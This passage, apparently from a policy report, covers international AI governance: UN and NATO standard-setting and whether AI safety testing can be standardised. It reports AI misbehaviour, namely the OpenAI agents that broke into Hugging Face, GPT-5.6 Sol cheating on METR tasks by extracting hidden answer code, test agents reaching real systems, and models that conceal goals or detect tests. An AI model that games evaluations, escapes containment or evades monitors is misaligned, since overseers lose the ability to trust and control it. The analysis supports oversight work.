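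ICAO's standards also rest on better knowledge than AI standards would. Engineers can test whether a cockpit alarm sounds when it should, and investigators can usually work out why an aircraft crashed. There is no comparable agreement on how to test whether an AI agent will obey its instructions. Finally, the Chicago treaty excludes military aircraft. This is workable because most aircraft are clearly either civil or military, whereas a bank and an army can use the same AI model.

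The IAEA comparison has a different weakness. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal the room that holds it, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy. AI chips are easier to count, but counting them shows how much computing power a country has, not what its models can do.

Even so, the IAEA model has political support. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of an interview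 with Politico. The call does not create an agency or specify any thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

### Speed

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel, and received its first report 22 months later. The panel warns that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on.

The Panel is nevertheless much faster than its predecessors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each assessment, and its equivalent for biodiversity takes three, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations). The AI panel reports every year and can publish briefs in between. Its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, came out about ten weeks after the attack. Briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports,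 and the Panel published this one as an unedited advance version.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) says the immediate lesson of the incident is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It added that the problem is "not only a question of speed", because safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. Speeding up the committees that set standards would not solve this problem.

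Setting a standard can also be slow, even when the analysis behind it is quick. If an AI agency took two years over each standard, as ICAO does, its tests would often be out of date when published. Like a joint body of professions, it could leave the test methods to its specialists and vote only on lasting duties. ICAO partly does this by keeping much of its detailed guidance in manuals that it can revise without a Council vote.

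### The great powers

The American government opposes a UN role in governing AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the Panel's members. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed the September call to explore enforcement, which any of them could veto.

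Stubb argues that both the United States and China would benefit from guardrails. According to DCNews, he would accept a body outside the UN if the UN's name put people off. His partner in the initiative, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, will take up the subject because they are more focused.

A smaller group could start sooner, and its members' markets might be large enough to influence AI companies. But most of the 118 countries outside the current discussions would still be left out, and including them is the main argument for the UN. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledged in November that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which leaves open how much of the work should go to the UN.

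The agreement in Doha suggests that nearly all governments can still support UN work on AI standards when the subject is technical and the result is voluntary. Governments would find it much harder to agree on safety rules that might delay an American or Chinese model.

### Independent experts

An expert panel loses its value if governments or companies can influence its findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, says governments argued over this when they designed the Panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any such say. The governments could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel would make its own rules.

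At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions and must approve the summary for policymakers. This gives them a reason to accept the findings, but it also lets them argue over the wording, and approval has become increasingly difficult. The AI panel avoids this delay because governments do not approve its conclusions, but a government that dislikes those conclusions can more easily dismiss them.

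Companies may be the greater worry. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke. One, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that in September 2026, when a journalist asked about warnings from former AI company employees, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has an obvious interest in calmer public debate. But Maria Ressa, a journalist and the Panel's co-chair, made a similar point at the same event, so Barral's job does not show that her view is wrong.

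In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel has not explained how it secures or demonstrates its independence. The Panel can reply that its members serve in a personal capacity and that four members cannot outvote the other 36. This reply would be more convincing if the Panel published each member's financial interests and kept members from drafting passages about their own employers.

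### Dependence on large companies

Some critics think that the UN's plans would strengthen the companies whose power it criticises. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and mainly asks how more countries can take part. Their participation requires private investment, much of it from the largest technology companies. A country might build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A proposed UN fund for AI could deepen that dependence if the same companies contributed the computing power and training.

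McNeil's criticism applies most clearly to programmes that help countries adopt AI, and less to those that help them test it. A health ministry can learn to check translations into Tigrinya without buying anything, and may find that it should not buy a translation system. A common test would also let the ministry compare a model from a large American company with an open one that it could run itself.

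Testing does not remove the dependence entirely. The ministry would need computing power to run the tests and the developer's permission to examine a closed model in depth. The Panel warns that countries that rely on foreign models may lose practical control over the standards and safeguards that apply to them. If the UN wants to give those countries more than representation, it could spend some of the money it raises on public laboratories that are accountable to them, and require companies that contribute to the fund to let those laboratories test their models.

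## NATO as a setter of AI standards

The UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to study military AI, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes. Neither therefore covers software that helps an army choose targets, although a mistake in it could kill people within minutes. NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, could set standards for military AI.

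NATO also has long experience of persuading sovereign states to use the same standards. It founded its first standardisation agency in 1951, and its standards now cover everything from ammunition sizes and rail gauges to the words soldiers use with each other, according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022). The NATO Standardization Office's *List of Current NATO Standards*, which seems to date from 2020, contains 969 standards and leaves out the more secret ones.

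NATO and its members also buy AI systems, and they can make a standard a condition of a contract. In 2025 NATO took only six months to buy the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning system from the American company Palantir, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *NATO tippjuht*. But NATO itself buys little compared with its members, so most of their influence as buyers would depend on 32 defence ministries setting the same condition.

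### How a STANAG works

NATO sets standards mainly through standardization agreements, or STANAGs. A STANAG is usually a short covering document in which allies agree to implement a standard, with the technical text in a separate publication. NATO may write that text itself or adopt a standard from a civil body such as ISO.

Suppose Denmark wants every ally's drone-detection software to report its confidence on the same scale. The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) divides the work into seven phases. Denmark sends its proposal to a senior NATO committee, which asks the allies whether they need such a standard and, if they do, approves the task. A working group looks for a suitable existing standard or writes a new one. Each ally then decides whether to ratify the agreement. The Office publishes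 it, the allies implement it, and the committee later reviews it. The Office's *AAP-03, Edition K, Version 1* (2018) lengthened the default interval between reviews from three years to five, which is a long time in AI. NATO also has a fast-track procedure, however.

An ally may ratify a STANAG "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". Poland, for example, might accept the Danish scale for new equipment but reserve the right to leave its old radars as they are. Enough reservations can leave an agreement with little effect. In 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, complained that 14 countries reserved the right to deviate from the standard for 155-millimetre artillery shells, which allies were then trying to supply to Ukraine.

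Even a country that ratifies a standard without reservations may not use it. It has to comply "to the maximum extent possible", and the Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* says that countries try to implement STANAGs on their own timelines and priorities. A national order may also be needed. In Estonia, NATO's directive on standardisation took effect through an order from the commander of the armed forces, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes* (2026). Somebody then has to pay to change the equipment. Allies report their progress through an online tool, but NATO cannot fine those that do nothing. Its best leverage is probably military. For instance, units had to meet NATO standards to qualify for the NATO Response Force, its former rapid-reaction force.

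Armies also follow standards their countries never ratified. In 1980 NATO drafted a STANAG for a common rifle magazine, so that soldiers from different countries could share ammunition in battle. The allies did not ratify it, but many bought rifles that accept the magazine because it was useful. They would not have the same reason to adopt a safety test that delays a new weapon.

### What Link 16 shares and what it throws away

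Link 16, a secure radio data link, is one of NATO's most successful standards. Suppose a Dutch frigate's radar picks up an aircraft. The frigate's computer combines the separate radar echoes into a track, a single record of the aircraft's position, speed and identity. The frigate sends the track in a fixed message format, so an American-built fighter can display it even though the fighter's own radar has not detected the aircraft.

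The standard carries only this processed information. The frigate discards as clutter any echo it cannot confidently identify. Two ships might each discard a faint echo from the same small drone, although the two echoes together would have revealed it. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal*, an analysis for a European think tank, explains that raw data would have overwhelmed the computers Link 16 was designed for. Delta, Ukraine's newer command system, combines raw data from drones, radars and intercepted signals.

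Even with Link 16, NATO has no single common format for exchanging data. Osborn's *NATO Builds Multinational Electronic Warfare "Universal Translator" for Networking & Attack* lists several other data links, including Link 11 and Link 22, that need software to pass messages between them. Link 16 is also expensive to change, because every country has to buy compatible radios and fit them to its ships and aircraft. An AI standard built around the limits of today's models could also become outdated, and probably much sooner than Link 16.

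### The six principles and the review board

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. They apply to the AI that NATO and its members develop or consider using. The table illustrates each principle with a question about software that identifies hostile drones.

| Principle | A question it might raise |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Would firing at the objects it marks as hostile comply with the laws of war? |
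| Responsibility and accountability | Which officer answers for the decision to fire? |
| Explainability and traceability | Can investigators later find out why it marked an object as hostile? |
| Reliability | How often does it mistake a light aircraft for a drone, in fog as well as sunshine? |
| Governability | Can the crew notice that it is misbehaving and switch it off? |
| Bias mitigation | Did the training data include the terrain and aircraft of the region where the army will use it? |

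Reliability and governability come closest to what most people mean by AI safety. The principles do not specify a test or an acceptable error rate, so two allies could both claim to follow them while using very different software.

NATO's defence ministers agreed in October 2022 to create a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practical rules. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. NATO (2023) reported that the first members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, which makes the board similar to the joint body of professions that some people want for civilian AI. But the board also has to help armies adopt AI quickly, and its published terms require it not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

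### What happened to the certification standard

The board's first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. Work began on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected to finish by the end of that year. The standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions check that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

NATO described the standard as a "process standard", so it would have covered how a team develops its software more than how well the software identifies drones. NATO's own commands and agencies would have had to comply "once issued", but member countries could have chosen whether to use it. A company selling only to the French army would not have had to follow it unless France asked.

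It is unclear from the public record whether NATO finished the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides by Mimi Nguyen (2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists the alliance's main steps on new technology. The list dates from nearly five months after the deadline and does not include the certification standard. This is weak evidence that NATO had not finished it, because the list consists mostly of strategies and plans.

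In late October 2024 Matthew Johnson, who directed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said that his team and NATO had jointly developed a NATO version of the team's toolkit. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* describes the American original as an interactive checklist that takes officials through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says that using it is voluntary. Johnson's team matched the NATO version to the six principles, but he said that it was not publicly available.

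NATO may have replaced the certification standard with the toolkit, or the toolkit may be the finished standard. As of early December 2026, no public document appears to show which is true, or to name any system that NATO has certified. The difference matters because certification requires an outside judge, whereas under the board's terms the people in charge of NATO's AI projects assess themselves.

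Johnson hoped that allies with similar procedures would eventually accept each other's certificates instead of repeating the checks. NATO has done something like this for drones since 2009. If a national authority certifies that a drone is airworthy under the relevant STANAG, other countries that have ratified the agreement should approve flights in their airspace more quickly. Those countries can read the detailed requirements and know which authority checked the drone. A self-assessment against an unpublished checklist would give them much less reason to trust an ally's AI.

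### Ankara, General Lynch and an AI translator

NATO's leaders mentioned AI only briefly when they met in Ankara on 8 July 2026. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), they said they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". "Interoperable" describes only the cloud, the shared computing network, although ECFR interprets the sentence as a pledge to make the AI models interoperable too. The declaration does not mention an AI standard.

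Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, had been more specific in May. The allies share commercial intelligence, such as a company's satellite images, through exceptions and workarounds. Military Times quotes Lynch as saying that when AI has processed the images, the allies must also agree on "whose model to use on what training data" and at what confidence threshold.

Suppose two NATO allies run the same satellite image of a port through their own software, and both systems put the chance that it shows a missile launcher at 70 per cent. One system reports anything scored above 60 per cent, and the other only anything above 90. A commander who receives only one report might think the systems disagree. A NATO standard that set a common threshold would prevent this, but only if 70 per cent means the same in both systems. The standard would therefore also need a test of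 whether about 70 of every 100 objects given that score are launchers.

Lynch also wanted one common AI model and interface for the whole alliance. That would avoid some of this confusion, but all 32 countries would share the model's weaknesses, and an enemy who learned to fool it could fool all of them. The French company Thales took a different approach with HexaForce, a command system it launched in September. Defense News' *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* (2026) reports that HexaForce uses NATO standards to connect existing systems and lets each country choose its own language model.

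In October, NATO tried to connect different command systems with AI as an alternative to STANAGs, its standardisation agreements, Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reported. The attempt was part of FUSE, a demonstration in Latvia that ran for nearly two weeks and, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, involved more than 30 countries and 100 companies.

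Under a STANAG, the maker of each system changes its software to send and receive an agreed format. An AI translator would instead read each system's own format and convert it for the others. If a Polish system records a drone's height in feet above sea level and a German one uses metres above the ground, the translator would have to convert the units and account for the height of the terrain. Using a translator could save years of waiting for every country to update its equipment.

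An AI translator might convert ten thousand messages correctly and then change "unidentified" to "hostile" in an unusual one. Engineers can check a fixed conversion rule once, but they would have to test an AI translator on many kinds of message and repeat the tests whenever the model changed. NATO would need a standard for how often a translator may be wrong and which mistakes it must never make.

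Public accounts of FUSE do not give error rates. NATO called FUSE an experiment, and The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats* reported that the next step was to assess the findings. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, said on 25 November that AI's ability to connect weapon systems was extraordinary news. However, AI has not made standardisation wholly obsolete, according to Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*.

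Combining data from different systems may not always require AI. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank* reports that, in a four-day experiment in Romania, American and allied forces combined data from three manufacturers' radars into one picture without modifying the radars. It does not attribute this to AI.

### From armies to civilian companies

Military standards have spread to civilian use before. In 1968 NATO published quality assurance requirements for its suppliers, which influenced a 1979 British standard. That standard became the basis for ISO's quality management standards, which over a million organisations now use. NATO has since incorporated the ISO text into its own requirements.

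So far, civilian AI standards have influenced military ones more than the reverse. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* says the American toolkit draws on NIST's risk framework and IEEE 7000, so NATO's version probably inherited parts of both. The direction of influence could still reverse, because NATO's directive includes a procedure for transferring its standards to civil bodies.

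NATO's AI standards are most likely to spread if they suit companies with both military and civilian customers. If NATO required AI suppliers to record which version of a model produced each report, a company selling the same model to an army and a bank might keep these records for both. A NATO test for AI translators could also help hospitals that need to exchange patient records. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, recommends NATO standards for continuous training in AI skills, and much of that training would suit civilian officials.

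NATO's limits on error rates would transfer less well to civilian use. An air-defence crew under missile attack may accept false alarms that would close a civilian airport. A civil regulator might copy a NATO test but would have to choose its own pass mark. NATO also has no authority over a company that sells only to consumers, and a large AI company could give up a military contract more easily than a specialist arms maker.

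### Working together and working safely

A STANAG is meant to meet an interoperability requirement, not to ensure safety. If a frigate mistakes an airliner for a missile, Link 16 will transmit the error to every ship in the fleet. Connecting AI systems may also add risks. The Atlantic Council study warns that complex AI-enabled systems can have accidents that are hard to distinguish from enemy interference.

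Forces that work together need some assurance that each other's equipment is safe. They cannot share ammunition that might explode early, so NATO's ammunition standards include safety rules and tests, and its drone STANAG covers airworthiness. Allies will want similar evidence before they connect their weapons to each other's AI. This gives them a reason to test for faults that endanger their own forces, but less military reason to test for faults that endanger only civilians near a target, even though the principle of lawfulness covers those faults.

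Speed is another difficulty. One NATO targeting programme aims to halve the time between receiving information and making a decision. Thales wants HexaForce to help plan 1,000 target missions a day, ten times as many as before. Thales says that an operator will still choose whether to fire, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, insisted on human control in a November speech, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. But 1,000 missions a day is about one every minute and a half, day and night. Even if several officers shared the work, each might have little time to question the software. A useful standard would specify what an officer must see and check before approving a strike.

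### Secret standards

NATO has not published its AI toolkit, so outsiders cannot read or criticise it. Secrecy can also obstruct the allies. Vandier said that NATO already has the technology to connect its systems but cannot yet share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He suggested that AI could select what an ally needs and mask the rest, although the software would need access to the classified data to do this.

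NATO is normally more open than it has been with the toolkit. In slides from 2018, the NATO Standardization Office tells authors to use the lowest classification possible and to put sensitive material in a separate supplement. An AI standard could follow this pattern, with a public test method and a secret list of the weapons and enemy tactics used in the test. The Pentagon put its own toolkit online, so the general questions in NATO's version can hardly be dangerous to reveal. Test results would be harder to publish because they might show an enemy how to defeat the system.

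### American software

European allies worry that common standards will tie them to American suppliers. Vandier said in May that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir. The ECFR analysis gives the example of new American software for operating drones. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force controls the updates, and European manufacturers say they cannot see substantial parts of the code. American export rules also cover some of it. Such rules initially prevented Ukraine from firing British and French missiles at targets inside Russia, because the missiles relied on American mission-planning software and data.

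Vandier wants companies to build interoperable systems so that countries can change suppliers. A standard for how systems connect would help, provided it did not require one company's product. The ECFR analysis goes further and proposes that all participating governments should see the code and that a multinational authority should certify and distribute it. If Washington refused, Europe and its closest partners could build their own system at considerable cost.

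Neither proposal would give allies access to the best models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the US government decides which allies may use the models most capable of cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A country with compatible equipment might still lack permission to connect the model it wanted.

### Countries outside the alliance

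Only about a sixth of the UN's member states belong to NATO. Partner countries may adopt its standards, and Ukraine already uses many of them, but China will not accept rules from an alliance that treats it as a strategic competitor. Johnson presented the American toolkit partly as a contrast to China's approach. A NATO standard for AI could therefore help to split standards between rival blocs.

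The allies could limit this problem by transferring suitable standards to ISO, where China has a vote. This might work for standards on keeping records or testing translation software, which reveal little about how a military fights. It would not be enough where the danger comes from two opposing systems reacting to each other. If a Chinese system mistook a NATO exercise for an attack, NATO's tests of its own software would not prevent the mistake. The two sides would have to negotiate a common rule, such as requiring human approval before either system could respond with force.

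## Whether AI safety can be standardised yet

An AI safety standard has to be based on well-established knowledge. ACM opposed licences for software engineers in 1999 because nobody knew how to guarantee dependable software. Sceptics now similarly question whether tests of AI systems are reliable enough to standardise, and whether a test would still be useful by the time a committee published it.

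### One model, three results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem of reliability when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

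Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
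|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on its confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

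### What a test standard would have to fix

A standard would have to define cheating and specify how testers look for it and score it to produce one comparable number. It would also have to fix the wording of the tasks and of the model's general instructions, because METR believes both affect how often a model cheats. It should state the longest time horizon the tasks can measure, so that companies don't advertise estimates beyond it, such as 270 hours, and require testers to publish the confidence interval with every estimate.

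Suppose testers give the agent that pays invoices 200 invoices, 20 of them forged. The agent finds the file that lists the forgeries and pays only the 180 genuine ones. One laboratory might record a perfect score and another a failure. A standard could make both record a failure, but neither would know how well the agent recognises a forged invoice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic scoring. A fixed rule can give the same wrong answer every time, and no measure of agreement between judges will expose the mistake, because there is no second judge.

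The tasks can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that people checked by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the whole set. Leading models had also been trained on some of the problems.

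*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that a single human review is therefore not enough, and describes a way to audit tests automatically before release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting a fault in the task before one in the model when every attempt fails. A standard could easily require laboratories to re-examine such tasks, but this would catch only tests that are too strict. Some coding tests accept wrong solutions, and the requirement would miss these because nobody has an obvious reason to re-examine a task that every model passes.

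Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment, and the UN's Scientific Panel has also warned of models that detect tests. An agent that refuses forged invoices when it detects a test might pay them in real use. A standard can require realistic tests, but testers cannot be sure that the model mistook the test for real work.

METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because the models could have learned to evade detection. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which they do not usually get in tests before release. A committee cannot yet set a meaningful pass mark for this danger, since an honest model and a deceptive one could get the same score.

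### AILuminate, a common test for chatbots

Companies want common tests despite these difficulties. Government safety institutes use different methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the differences between the British and American methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

The non-profit organisation MLCommons has tried to provide a common measure called AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can practise on half of its 24,000 prompts, while MLCommons keeps the other half secret for grading. A group of language models judges the answers, and people check a small sample.

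The grade depends mainly on how a system compares with a reference, which is the weaker of the two best small, open models. A system with at most half the reference's rate of unacceptable answers is "Very Good", one with a similar rate is "Good", and one with three times the rate or more is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of 0.1 per cent unacceptable answers.

If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of prompts and a chatbot does so for 0.8 per cent, the chatbot is graded "Very Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.5 per cent, the same chatbot drops to "Fair". The threshold therefore tightens as technology improves, without a committee having to renegotiate it. The drawback is that a good grade means only that a system is better than its rivals, all of which might be unsafe.

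MLCommons also requires companies to label results from old versions as obsolete, and it can ban a developer that breaks its rules. These are useful features for any standard in a fast-moving field.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. They designed the judging models to miss as few bad answers as possible, so the models wrongly mark many good answers as bad, and the margin of error can span more than one grade. Each test is a single question and answer, without expert attackers who adapt to what the chatbot says. In a preliminary study for the project, an automatic tool raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps, so a fixed list of prompts can badly understate what a persistent attacker could do. Medical, legal and financial advice counts as acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is false.

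AILuminate has since grown to include French and Chinese versions, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 109 models tested. A separate test covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in normal use, but its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the models, so a buyer cannot use it to choose between them. AILuminate can help a customer check whether a chatbot will explain how to commit fraud. It cannot yet show whether an agent will pay a fraudster, because MLCommons is still developing a test for agents.

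### The test accidents of 2026

Engineers know more about running dangerous tests safely than about interpreting the results, yet several organisations failed to contain their tests in 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown software flaw, but other accidents had simpler causes.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In a separate OpenAI case, a test environment from the contractor Irregular should have had no internet connection but did, and the model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular said its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same fault in one test.

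Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to see what a real attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that investigators found no resulting harm.

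The table shows how much of a standard for such tests somebody could have written before July 2026.

| Requirement | What people already knew | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Give software only the access it needs, and block all other connections | An agreed way to grade how well a test environment contains an agent |
| Monitoring | Watch for unusual activity and keep records | Good evidence on whether an agent can evade the monitor |
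| Stopping and restarting | Plan in advance how to shut a system down, and check it before restarting | Agreed signs that an agent has left its task |
| Incident reports | Tell the victims and the authorities about a break-in | A definition that covers an agent acting without an attacker |

The best evidence for the middle column is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing AI test environments. Its ten voluntary practices draw explicitly on existing cybersecurity guidance. The recommendations include limiting what an agent can reach and preparing ways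 to stop it quickly. The agencies also recommend checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Six agencies from five countries had already issued similar advice on 1 May, in guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance covered configuration risks and the management of third-party components, according to ExecutiveGov. A missing standard was therefore probably not the main cause of the accidents.

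A standard could still have made the advice easier to check. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of the software company Coder found almost no existing framework that scored the isolation of a single test environment. A draft from March 2026 does, dividing isolation into seven layers, such as the network and passwords, and scoring the strength of each from 0 to 4. A barrier that the software inside can ignore scores 1. A standard could require at least 3 on every layer before anyone tests a model's skill at cyberattacks.

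The definition of an incident needed the most new thought. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing US definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). The October document introduced the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. It would be a control incident if the invoice agent started moving money without any instruction, but not if a stranger had hidden an instruction in an email, because an attacker would then have directed the agent. A company may need weeks to find out which of these happened, so any reporting deadline should run from the discovery of the harm, not of its cause.

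Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October document leaves victims exposed. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary. Of the organisations Anthropic could reach after its three cases, two had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

SC Media suggests a further requirement, that testers record exactly how they configured each test, so that if they discover a fault three months later they can tell which runs it affected. Software companies already keep such records when they change a live system.

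Without internet access, AISI's test would have revealed less about what an attacker could do, so a standard could not simply forbid it. After the accident, and before resuming most of its tests, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A standard could similarly require a written reason for each connection and live monitoring whenever one is open.

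### Nine doublings

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in the 36 months that an ISO/IEC project may take. If the best agents could handle one-hour tasks when the committee started, they could handle 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time human work, when it finished.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put it at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become under each assumption.

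| Time to write the standard | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 512 times | 147 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

The trend may not continue, and METR's trouble with Sol shows how hard it already is to measure long tasks. An agent that can work 512 times as long is also not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. But even on the slowest assumption, a test built from one-hour tasks would reveal little about the agents on sale when the standard was published.

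Supporters of early standards can reply that requirements for how people work go out of date more slowly than numerical thresholds. A rule that testers must check their monitors before restarting an agent makes sense whether the agent works for an hour or a month. NIST published no new edition of its general guide to handling computer security incidents between 2012 and 2025.

This reply is largely right, but processes become outdated too. A requirement that an engineer watch every test would stop working if a laboratory ran a thousand agents at once. If a rule requires testers to monitor agents, another test is needed to check whether the monitor would catch a clever agent. The US agencies themselves expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of their practices.

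### Faster ways to write a standard

A committee that cannot wait three years can issue a publicly available specification, a provisional document that has traditionally needed only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. It lapses after a few years unless the committee replaces it with a more permanent document. Adopting an outside organisation's document can also be quick. OpenDocument, a file format for office software, went from submission to publication as an international standard in about a year, between 2005 and 2006. But it had already taken more than two years to write, so this route works best when a good text already exists.

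NIST tries to supply such texts. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, it writes "zero drafts", collects public comments and offers the result to standards organisations as a starting point. This shortens drafting but not voting. NIST can attract comment. According to its slides from May 2026, a request for information on agent security drew over 500 responses, which will inform a set of security controls for agents.

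But national agencies can be slow too. In July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST add AI to its guidance on handling incidents. A NIST workshop in May 2026 still opened with a session called "Sketching the Problem Space". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that the ten practices came out in October. The process took 15 months, or nearly four doublings at Anthropic's rate, even though the document was voluntary and needed no international vote.

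Revising a standard on a schedule would help more than publishing the first edition sooner. If a small technical group replaced the test tasks every three months, it would have to run the old and new tests on the same systems each time. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score meant a worse agent or a harder test.

### Writing too early and waiting too long

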